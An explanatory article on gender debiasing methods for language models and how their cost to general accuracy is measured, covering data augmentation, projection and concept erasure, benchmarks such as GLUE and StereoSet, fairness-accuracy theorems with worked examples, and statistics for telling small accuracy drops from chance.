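# The accuracy cost of gender debiasing in language models, and how it is measured

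## Gender debiasing and the measurement of general accuracy

Gender debiasing is any change to a language model's training data, weights, internal activations, prompts or outputs that is intended to make the model rely less on gender stereotypes. A language model learns to assign probabilities to words in context from huge collections of human writing, so it also learns the stereotypes in that writing. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023) gives the usual example of a biased model filling the blank in "___ is a nurse" and giving "She" a higher probability than "He".

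Suppose the developers of such a model want to break the link. They might train it further on text in which nurses are men as often as women, then check that the two pronouns come out about equally likely. They also have to show that the model can still do the ordinary work people use it for, such as sorting film reviews, answering science questions or working out whom a pronoun refers to. The model's general accuracy is its performance on tasks like these, which were not designed to test for bias. The accuracy cost of debiasing is the score of the original model, without the debiasing step, minus the score of the debiased model on the same test data.

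### Families of debiasing methods

Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, sort debiasing methods by whether they intervene in training, in the model's internals, or during text generation.

The most direct approach changes the training data. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped, so "He is a nurse" is added alongside "She is a nurse". The swapping is usually done by a script, which can make mistakes. Kaneko and colleagues note that a blind swap also turns "She gets pregnant" into "He gets pregnant", and *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), which applies CDA to Maltese, reports remaining grammatical errors because of that language's gendered structure. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, describe two simpler treatments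 for a system that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. Balancing drops or duplicates biographies until each occupation has as many women as men. Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she", "husband" and "Mrs".

Extra dropout needs no word lists. Dropout is a routine training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step, mostly to keep the network from memorising its data. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, raised the dropout rates of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. In the large version, they used 15% for the attention weights, which link the words of a sentence to one another, and 20% for the hidden activations. They hypothesise that the interruptions weaken associations like the one between "nurse" and "she". However, the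 technique does not target gender specifically, and it may also weaken useful associations.

Projection methods work on vectors, the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent words or sentences. If v is a direction of length one that carries gender information, the method replaces each vector h with h − (h·v)v, which removes h's component along v. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, describe two ways of finding such directions. SentenceDebias takes pairs of sentences that differ only in a gendered word and extracts the main directions in which their vectors vary. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a simple classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the directions the classifier used, and repeats with a new classifier. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) extends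 the idea to nonlinear changes and also tracks whether a new classifier can still predict a person's profession from the altered vectors.

Weight editing debiases a model by changing its parameters. In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) traced gender associations in Meta's LLaMA models to particular layers and multiplied the weight matrices in those layers by a projection. This brings the probabilities of "he" and "she" closer together after a prompt about a lifeguard, for example. In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train small auxiliary networks to compute the weight changes. One term of the training objective brings the probabilities of "soft" and "determined" closer together in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". A second term protects general ability by keeping the probability of a word that makes no sense there, such as "fish",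 from changing.

Preference training gives the model two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. *BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024) includes a prompt to choose "he" or "she" in a sentence about a nurse giving a patient medication. The preferred answer is that the sentence does not specify the nurse's gender, and the rejected answer is "she", on the grounds that nurses are usually women.

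Activation steering changes a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it runs, and leaves its weights alone. *DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) replaces a layer's activation h with h + λ(a⊙h + b), where a and b are vectors learned in training and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Setting λ to zero gives the original model, and raising it strengthens the correction. The paper's example of gender bias is an assistant that picks the man when a visually impaired user asks it to find the doctor in an image.

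Prompting changes only the model's input and how its output words are selected. The simplest form instructs the model to check for stereotypes before it answers. Self-Debias, which Meade and colleagues also describe, first prompts the model to write text that discriminates by gender, identifies which words become more likely, and then lowers their probability in the real answer. Because Self-Debias doesn't change the model's internals, its effect cannot carry over to a classifier built on top of the model.

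Some systems combine these families. Lan and colleagues train a small add-on and switch it on only when an input resembles a stored stereotype. If a test has few such inputs, the add-on stays off for most questions and the model answers as the original would, so a small drop in accuracy is weak evidence of how the add-on affects accuracy.

### The before-and-after comparison

Whatever the method, the basic measurement is the same:

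1. Take the original model and keep an untouched copy.
2. Apply the debiasing method to a second copy and change nothing else.
3. Run both copies on the same held-out test set, a collection of labelled examples that played no part in training or in the choice of settings.
4. Subtract the debiased model's score from the original model's score.

If the original model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the debiased model answers 794, the accuracy cost is 80.0 − 79.4 = 0.6 percentage points. Whether this difference is more than chance depends on the number of examples and the random seeds of the training runs. Some papers, including those by Kaneko and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, instead subtract the original model's accuracy from the debiased model's, so a loss is negative in their tables.

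The second step is difficult for a model like BERT, which cannot classify anything until it is fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller dataset for the task. Meade and colleagues debias the model before fine-tuning it, so the later training may repair damage caused by debiasing. Kaneko and colleagues debias during fine-tuning, so the loss of accuracy they measure may differ. Recent chat models can answer test questions without being fine-tuned for each task, so they mostly avoid this problem.

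The debiased and original models can also differ in more than the debiasing. Meade and colleagues apply CDA or extra dropout during an additional round of training on Wikipedia, which the original model never had. Any difference between the two models then mixes the effect of debiasing with the effect of more training. A cleaner baseline would be the original model after the same additional round on unswapped text with ordinary dropout.

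If a debiasing method's strength can be adjusted, its bias and accuracy must be measured at the same setting, because the method might remove bias at one strength but preserve accuracy only at a weaker one. *GGSS* (2026), which steers models that handle both images and text, treats as separate questions whether steering reduces demographic sensitivity and whether the model retains its general reasoning ability at that same strength.

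Researchers normally divide labelled examples into three sets. They use training data to adjust the model's weights, and validation data, also called development data, to choose settings such as the dropout rate or the number of layers to edit. They keep test data out of both steps and use it for the final score. If someone tries twenty settings and keeps the best one, its validation score is partly due to luck and is likely to be higher than its score on new examples. Allam, for instance, chose among versions of the training objective by their accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, and then reported BBQ accuracy for the best version. That figure is probably somewhat too high. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, were stricter, drawing their conclusions on development data and then running each system once on the test sets.

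Many of the published accuracy losses from debiasing come from GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks, and many of those were measured on its validation sets. Validation scores are easier to get because the validation labels are public. GLUE's organisers keep the test labels private, so a researcher has to upload predictions to a server that limits the number of submissions. Meade and colleagues and Kaneko and colleagues both used the validation labels. Kaneko and colleagues had little choice, because they wanted separate scores for the examples that contain gendered words, which requires a label for every example.

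I expect validation data to distort the difference between two models' scores less than it distorts a single model's score, since much of the optimism affects both models and cancels.

If researchers tune the debiasing method on the same examples they use to measure accuracy but leave the original model at its defaults, the debiased model's score will be too high and the measured loss of accuracy too low. Kaneko and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they took their debiasing settings from earlier studies and used default settings for the tasks.

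### Yardsticks of general accuracy

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, suits tasks with one answer per question. For tasks where a system has to find items, researchers use F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the items the system marks that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the correct items that it finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a system that finds very little or marks nearly everything gets a low score even if its precision or recall is high.

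GLUE's tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two questions ask the same thing (QQP) and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE). The overall score is usually an unweighted average across tasks, although they differ greatly in size. Kaneko and colleagues count 40,430 examples in the validation set of QQP but only 71 in that of WNLI, a task about pronouns, so a single answer changes the WNLI score by 1.4 percentage points.

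OntoNotes, a large collection of English text annotated by hand, is the standard test for coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Zhao and colleagues report F1 scores for whole systems that must find and group the expressions themselves, while Webster and colleagues report F1 for yes-or-no decisions, a much easier task, so a figure near 67 from the first cannot be compared directly with one near 0.93 from the second. Another common task, Bias in Bios, is to predict people's occupations from web biographies, and its scores depend on the make-up of the test set. Orgad and colleagues trim theirs so that every occupation has equal numbers of women and men, which means that guessing from gender does not improve the score.

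Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each successive word or word piece. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely options. BERT does not predict text from left to right, so Meade and colleagues instead compute pseudo-perplexity, hiding one piece at a time and using the probability that BERT gives to the hidden piece.

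The language modeling score comes from *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), a bias test with 16,995 items. Each item has a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion, such as "soft", "determined" and "fish" in a sentence about girls and boys. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a sensible completion a higher probability than the unrelated one. This is a fairly easy test, since few capable models rank "fish" first, and a model can lose much of its knowledge without its score changing much.

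Researchers usually check the general accuracy of recent models with exam-like questions. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to mathematics, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses it to test whether steering disturbs factual knowledge. ARC consists of school science questions, with 1,172 in the test portion of its harder Challenge set. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems that require the model to produce the final number. Lan and colleagues add PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. Limisiewicz and colleagues give the model no worked examples before the ARC questions, while Lan and colleagues give it five. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, although either condition is suitable for comparing a model with its own debiased version.

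### Bias tests, and why a bias score is not enough

Five bias tests recur in this literature.

- WinoBias, by Zhao and colleagues, has 3,160 sentences built on 40 occupations. In "The nurse notified the patient that his shift would be ending in an hour", a system must link "his" to the nurse, against the stereotype. A system passes if it is equally accurate on sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it.
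- Winogender, by Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, has 720 sentences in sets that differ only in the pronoun. A paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though "she", "he" or "they" knew it was too late, and the right answer is the paramedic every time. *WinoPron* (2024) later corrected problems in these sentences.
- StereoSet's stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the model gives the stereotypical completion a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. The ideal is 50, so *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a lower score is not always better.
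- CrowS-Pairs compares two nearly identical sentences, one that expresses a stereotype and one that violates it. The ideal is again 50.
- BBQ asks multiple-choice questions about short scenes. Some scenes leave the answer open, and the model should decline to guess. Others supply the missing fact, and the model should use it. The ideal bias score is zero.

None of these can certify that a model is free of bias. Rudinger and colleagues say their own test may demonstrate bias in a system but cannot prove its absence. A good average can also hide opposite errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a hiring model that favours men both as doctors and as nurses. The first preference fits the stereotype and the second contradicts it, so they cancel out in the average.

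A model that picks StereoSet completions at random is useless as a language model, but it chooses the stereotype half of the time and so earns, on average, a perfect stereotype score of 50. Meade and colleagues conclude that a debiased model may improve its stereotype score simply by becoming a worse language model.

Nadeem and colleagues anticipated the problem and combined the two scores into one, the idealized CAT score (ICAT). ICAT equals lms × min(ss, 100 − ss)/50, where lms is the language modeling score and ss is the stereotype score. The first three rows below are their reference cases, and the last two are invented examples that show how the formula behaves.

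| Model | Language modeling score | Stereotype score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Always picks the stereotype | any | 100 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Invented model before debiasing | 90 | 60 | 72 |
| The same model after debiasing | 80 | 55 | 72 |

ICAT does reveal the random model's weakness. But in the last two rows, the model's language modeling score falls by ten points, its stereotype score improves by five, and its ICAT stays the same. The loss of accuracy is visible only in the separate language modeling score.

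A model can also pass the other bias tests by guessing at random. A coreference system that picks randomly between the two people in a WinoBias sentence is equally accurate whether the sentence matches or contradicts the stereotype, so it passes. Random answers score 50 on CrowS-Pairs, which counts as unbiased, and give a bias score of about zero on BBQ. BBQ also reports accuracy separately, which would reveal the guessing. MMLU would reveal it too, because every question has four options and a random guesser gets about 25% right.

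## When removing gender information must lower accuracy

Debiasing can lower accuracy by removing gender information that was useful for the task, or by damaging something unrelated to gender. The mathematical results mostly concern the loss of useful information. The size of that loss depends on the test data as well as the model, which is easiest to see in a small invented example.

### Nurses and surgeons

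Suppose a classifier has to decide whether each of 1,000 short biographies describes a nurse or a surgeon. Half are nurses (450 women and 50 men) and half are surgeons (100 women and 400 men). In each of these four groups, the text makes the job clear in 80% of the biographies. In the other 20%, the only clue is gender.

On the unclear biographies, the classifier is most accurate when it guesses "nurse" for women and "surgeon" for men, which is right 85% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 97%. A classifier that ignores gender can only guess at random on these biographies and is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 90%. Ignoring gender therefore lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points. No debiasing method can avoid this loss, because the unclear biographies contain nothing else that distinguishes nurses from surgeons.

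On a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each job, guessing by gender is right only half the time. The same two classifiers then both score 90%, so removing gender information no longer lowers accuracy. If the test set reverses the correlation, so that 90% of the nurses are men and 80% of the surgeons are women, guessing by gender is right 15% of the time and ignoring gender improves accuracy.

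| Test set | Guesses by gender that are right | Accuracy with gender | Accuracy without gender | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 85% | 97% | 90% | 7 points |
| Equal numbers of women and men in each job | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Reversed correlation | 15% | 83% | 90% | −7 points |

With two equally common jobs, removing gender information lowers accuracy by u(r − 0.5), where u is the share of biographies that leave the job unclear and r is the share of those for which guessing from gender gives the right job. Rebalancing the test set changes r. Longer biographies, or a model that picks up subtler clues, would reduce u. If the job were clear in 90% of the biographies, accuracy on the original test set would fall by only 3.5 percentage points.

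The 7-point drop also combines losses for some people with gains for others. The classifier that guesses by gender is right for every female nurse and male surgeon, but for only 80% of the male nurses and female surgeons. The classifier that ignores gender is right for 90% of each group, so the 850 people who fit the stereotype lose ten points of accuracy and the 150 exceptions gain ten. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes the same pattern: relying on an attribute that merely correlates with the answer lowers overall accuracy only slightly when exceptions are rare, and much more when they make up a larger share of the test data. One remedy is to average the groups' accuracies, which gives 90% for both classifiers here.

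### A lower bound on error when predictions are independent of gender

Some definitions of fairness ask for more than ignoring gender. Demographic parity requires the classifier to predict "nurse" for the same share of women as of men. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this must cause errors whenever the two groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of them really are nurses:

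error rate for women + error rate for men ≥ |base rate for women − base rate for men|

In the original set of biographies, 450 of the 550 women and 50 of the 450 men are nurses, which gives base rates of 0.818 and 0.111. The error rates for women and men must therefore sum to at least 0.818 − 0.111, or about 0.71, so at least one group must have an error rate of 35% or more.

Each wrong prediction changes the number of people predicted to be nurses in a group by at most one, so a group's predicted share of nurses can't differ from its true share by more than its error rate. The true shares are 0.818 for women and 0.111 for men. If both groups have the same predicted share p, the error rate for women is at least the distance between p and 0.818, and the error rate for men is at least the distance between p and 0.111. These distances sum to at least 0.707 for any p, so the two error rates do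 too.

The bound holds for any algorithm, even one that could otherwise classify everyone's job correctly. To reach parity with the fewest mistakes, such a classifier would label all the women correctly and mislabel about 318 of the 400 male surgeons as nurses. It would then label about 82% of both men and women as nurses, and its overall accuracy would be 68%.

Parity is a much stronger requirement than not using gender. The classifier that ignores gender is 90% accurate, with an error rate of 10% for women and 10% for men. These rates sum to 0.20, which is below Zhao and Gordon's bound. This is possible because the classifier does not satisfy parity. It predicts "nurse" for 75% of the women and 19% of the men, since the clear biographies reveal people's jobs and the jobs differ by gender. Zhao and Gordon also note that hiding the group from a classifier does not produce parity.

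Parity may require a classifier to use gender. According to *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), the most accurate classifier under a fairness constraint can often be described as using a different decision threshold for each group. It predicts "nurse" when the probability is at least one half plus an adjustment specific to the group, rather than at least one half for everyone.

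The bound is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost by ignoring gender. On the test set with the reversed correlation, the base rates swap and the bound is again 0.71, but ignoring gender raises accuracy by 7 points.

Most bias tests for language models do not require parity. WinoBias, for example, requires only equal accuracy on sentences that match a gender stereotype and sentences that contradict it. A classifier that ignores gender would pass such a test, so Zhao and Gordon's bound does not show that a model must lose accuracy to pass.

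### When the labels or the sample are biased

The calculations so far assume that the test labels are correct and that the test set resembles the people the system will serve. Suppose instead that the labels are a manager's judgments of 500 men and 500 women, half of each group qualified. The manager wrongly rejects 50 of the 250 qualified women and judges everyone else correctly. A classifier that copies the manager scores 100% on these labels, but only 95% of its decisions are correct. Replacing it with a classifier that judges everyone correctly would lower measured accuracy to 95% and raise true accuracy to 100%.

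Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea with simulated data, because real datasets rarely come with a second, unbiased set of labels. They assumed that the true labels are statistically independent of the protected group, which they call the "we're all equal" assumption. They then corrupted the labels to varying degrees and trained ordinary and fairness-aware classifiers on them. The fairness-aware classifiers were sometimes less accurate when scored on the corrupted labels, as earlier studies had found. But they were more accurate than the ordinary classifier when scored on the true labels, and their lead grew as the label bias increased.

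The assumption did not guarantee this result, since a classifier that guesses at random is also fair, but the result does depend on the assumption. The researchers repeated the test on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in which recorded reoffending rates differ between groups. Enforcing parity there at first lowered accuracy on the uncorrupted labels, and raised it only once they had added enough label bias.

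Wick and colleagues also simulated selection bias, in which the training sample contains a correlation that is absent from the wider population. Two of their fairness-aware methods overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A third, which enforced parity on a large unlabelled sample without selection bias, stayed close to perfectly fair and was more accurate than the ordinary classifier. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these results and concludes that reweighing, which weights training examples so that label and group become independent, corrects selection bias but not label bias. Wick and colleagues had counted reweighing among the methods that overcorrected, so it is still unclear which method suits which bias.

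Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In their model the labels are correct, but the features are noisier for the disadvantaged group. They also assume that half of each group has the positive label, that the data are unlimited and that the classifier may use group membership. They measure fairness by equal opportunity, which requires the classifier to reject qualified people at the same rate in both groups.

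Their numerical example uses exam scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well. The most accurate cutoff is 2 for the advantaged group, which rejects 2.3% of its qualified people, and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, which rejects 6.7%. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 makes these rejection rates equal, but it raises the disadvantaged group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1% because more unqualified people pass.

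If the exam separated both groups equally well, with unqualified people averaging 0 in each, a cutoff of 2 would be both the fairest and the most accurate choice for everyone. Dutta and colleagues prove that it is always mathematically possible to construct an "ideal" distribution on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate, but this doesn't establish that the distribution describes any real population. They also show that additional features reduce the trade-off exactly when they carry information about the label that the existing features lack. In the nurse example, this means biographies that leave fewer jobs unclear.

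Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) narrow the claim in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*. They point out that the guarantee from Dutta and colleagues does not translate easily into standard fairness measures. They use a stricter definition, under which a distribution is ideal only if the best classifier is exactly fair for every weighting of the different kinds of error. When a single feature follows a bell curve in every group, one necessary condition is that the odds of each label are the same in both groups. The nurse example is far from meeting this condition, because nurses outnumber surgeons by 4.5 to 1 among the women, while surgeons outnumber nurses by 8 to 1 among the men.

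How well these replies apply to a language model depends on the task. In occupation prediction, each biography is labeled with the person's actual job, so biased labels are a weak explanation for lost accuracy. The sample could still be biased, for instance if male nurses rarely have biographies on the web. The replies are stronger when the labels are human judgments, such as who deserved an interview.

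### What LEACE proves about erasing gender

Other theorems concern the vectors inside a model. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict gender from a set of vectors better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for women and men. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight and adds up the results. The averages are the same exactly when every entry has zero covariance with gender.

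Many transformations would achieve this, including one that replaces every vector with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new, among all transformations that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average vector. The matrix W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The method then subtracts the result from x. With two genders, it removes a single direction.

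The theorem does not determine how LEACE affects task accuracy, because the formula contains no information about the task. An edit can move the vectors as little as possible and still change accuracy more than another edit would. In the nurse example, the average vectors for women and men differ partly because their jobs differ, so the direction that LEACE removes also carries information about jobs.

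*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) makes this precise with a proof. A linear score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, regardless of gender, averages 0.818 over all women and 0.111 over all men. After LEACE, those two averages must be equal, so a score can still separate the jobs only if it treats women and men in the same job differently. If the separation between jobs stays at 1 for both genders, women's scores must fall by 0.707 relative to men's. Female nurses then average 0.293 and male surgeons 0, so the two largest groups become hard to tell apart.

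Suppose the scores also follow bell curves of equal width, and the score ranks a nurse above a surgeon of the same gender 95% of the time. It then ranks a female nurse above a male surgeon only about 69% of the time, and a male nurse above a female surgeon more than 99% of the time.

The measurements by He and colleagues come from images, not text, but they fit this account. They used LEACE to erase information about whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube, then tested how well classifiers detected a collapsed lung. The two are about as strongly associated as gender and job in the nurse example. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. After erasure, the probability that a random image with a collapsed lung scored above a random image without one fell from 0.907 to 0.731 for a linear classifier, but only from 0.918 to 0.897 for a small neural network.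 The network could use nonlinear patterns, which LEACE does not remove. Nonlinear classifiers may therefore also recover the erased attribute.

The losses were much smaller across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In most pairs, the two attributes were weakly associated. A formula that used only measurements made before the erasure closely predicted the main part of the linear classifiers' loss.

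They also changed the goal of the erasure, using a variant of LEACE that removes the attribute's linear signal within each task label. In the nurse example, this would remove the differences between women and men who share a job but keep the difference that follows from the jobs themselves, so it comes closer to "not using gender" than to parity. On the X-rays, it cut the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. On the photographs, the improvement was concentrated in strongly associated pairs and was not statistically significant overall.

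Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by predicting professions from BERT's vectors for real biographies. LEACE lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised members of a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the altered vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158. LEACE's guarantee allows this because LEACE equalises the average vectors of all women and all men, not those of women and men in the same profession.

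Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if one refits a linear classifier after the erasure, without any penalty on large weights, every projection that removes the same directions leads to identical predictions. Choosing a different projection therefore cannot avoid the loss in that setting. This applies even to SPLICE, the method the paper introduces, which removes the same direction as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label.

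The choice does matter when the classifier has such a penalty, or when nobody refits the final layer, as is usual with a language model. On a biographies test set in which gender and profession were uncorrelated, SPLICE's advantage was larger when the two were more strongly correlated in the training data. The researchers say they have no theory of when preserving the covariance improves accuracy.

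Their tests on Llama models illustrate a loss of accuracy that rebalancing the test set would not remove. Sometimes gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "waitress", and a model needs it to choose the right pronoun. In Llama 3 8B, LEACE and SPLICE both removed the stereotypical association between professions and gender, but they also weakened the model's use of factual gender. A one-unit increase in a profession's factual association with men originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. This multiplier fell to 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLICE.

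Erasure that prevents even nonlinear classifiers from recovering gender also has a limit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if the new vectors Z carry no information about a concept A, the information they keep about the original vectors X is at most H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The proof assumes a finite set of possible vectors, each belonging to only one gender, so perfect erasure must remove at least as much information as gender itself contains, which is just under one bit in the nurse example. A loss of that size could matter because the label "nurse or surgeon" is also only one bit, but the theorem does not determine how much of the job information survives.

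Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) study the question experimentally in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Their method reduces the vectors' statistical dependence on gender in small steps, and they record task accuracy along the way. They found that erasing gender information lowered accuracy less for vectors from more capable language models, which keep gender and task information more separate. This is encouraging for current models, though the experiments don't prove that it holds in general.

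### Damage to unrelated abilities

These results don't predict how much a real method harms abilities unrelated to gender. Belrose and colleagues showed how large such harm can be by erasing part-of-speech information, such as noun or verb, at every layer of several language models. They measured the prediction error in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, the error was 0.69 before erasure and stayed at 0.69 when they removed the same number of random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older projection method called SAL. A model that used only word frequencies would have an error of 2.90.

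Removing part-of-speech information was bound to increase prediction error, because predicting words requires grammar. LEACE and SAL both prevent linear classifiers from detecting parts of speech, but SAL increased the error far more. The researchers attribute the difference to SAL's damage to other useful features. Iterative nullspace projection is cruder still. In a related test on BERT, it removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17.

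The theorems about vectors apply even less to methods such as retraining on gender-swapped text or adding an instruction to the prompt, because these methods do not remove a defined direction. Ignoring gender should not lower accuracy on arithmetic problems. If a debiased model gets worse at arithmetic, the method has damaged something else, and the size of that damage has to be measured.

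## How to tell a small accuracy drop from chance

A debiased model that scores half a point below the original may really be worse, or it may have had an unlucky training run or an unlucky set of test questions. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, separate three sources of chance:

- The pre-training seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the text when a model is first trained.
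- The fine-tuning seed fixes the order of the examples in later training, and the starting weights of any layers added for the task.
- The test set is a finite sample of all the questions that someone could have asked.

Which sources of chance variation matter depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether one particular debiased model is less accurate already has that model's weights, so it only has to allow for chance in which examples are in the test set. A researcher who claims that a method reduces accuracy only slightly is also predicting how it will affect models that haven't been trained yet, which requires training with several random seeds.

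Repeating pre-training with different seeds takes much more computing than repeating fine-tuning. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT from scratch, and each took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Researchers working with today's much larger models almost always start from a single pre-trained checkpoint, and their results may not hold for another checkpoint.

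### From raw scores to a confidence interval

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes an original and a debiased model with five seeds each and tests all ten resulting models on the same questions. The scores below are invented.

| Seed | Original | Debiased | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 85.7 | 85.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 84.5 | 84.1 | 0.4 |
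| Mean | 85.0 | 84.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

For n scores x₁ to xₙ, the mean and the standard deviation are

x̄ = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n

s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1))

The original model's scores differ from their mean by −0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.7 and −0.5. The squared differences add up to 1.00. Dividing by 4 gives 0.25, and the square root is 0.50.

The standard deviation measures how much single runs vary. A sixth run of the original model would typically land about half a point from 85.0. The standard error, s/√n, measures how precisely the researcher knows the mean, and is 0.22 here. More runs reduce the standard error but not the standard deviation, because they don't make single runs less variable.

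The standard error of the difference between two means is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) = √(0.25/5 + 0.25/5) = 0.32

A 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus a multiple of this standard error. The multiple is 1.96 for large samples, but 2.31 for five runs per model because the standard deviations are less certain. The interval is 0.5 ± 0.73, or −0.23 to 1.23, so these ten runs are compatible with either a small gain in accuracy or a loss of more than a point.

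Papers often print such results as 85.0 ± 0.5 and 84.5 ± 0.5. The overlap does not show that there is no difference, though readers may take it that way. With 25 seeds per model and the same means and standard deviations, the two ranges would overlap exactly as much, but the standard error of the difference would be 0.14. The confidence interval for the drop would then run from 0.22 to 0.78, which is good evidence of a loss.

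The ± sign is also ambiguous, since some authors use it for the standard deviation and others for the standard error. Researchers should state which they mean and which source of random variation it covers, according to an author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) is a good example. It gives the formula for its standard deviations and says that they are neither confidence intervals nor significance tests, and that some come from varying the seed of only one training stage.

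### How many seeds are enough

The power of an experiment is the probability that it detects a drop that is really there. To detect a drop of d points when single runs have a standard deviation of s, the number of seeds needed per model is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. If the drop and the standard deviation are both 0.5 points, n is about 16 seeds per model, or 17 with a correction for small samples. Detecting a drop of 0.25 points would take about 63 seeds per model, because halving the drop quadruples the number of runs needed.

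If each model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, an experiment with five seeds per model has only about a 29% chance (its power) of detecting a real half-point drop. The drops it does detect will usually be overestimates, because an observed difference must be at least 0.73 points to count as significant.

### How much scores vary between seeds

The number of runs needed therefore depends heavily on s, which varies widely between models and tasks. The problem became well known with BERT. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT hundreds of times, changing only the seeds, and found substantial differences in its scores. The same year, Card, Henderson and colleagues concluded in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that several GLUE test sets were too small for most of the comparisons researchers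 were making with them.

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 relative of BERT, with five seeds per task. The spread of scores across seeds was 0.07 on QQP and 0.16 on QNLI, two GLUE tasks with large datasets. On RTE in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it was 18.22. They call these figures variances, but their formula takes a square root, which would make them standard deviations in percentage points.

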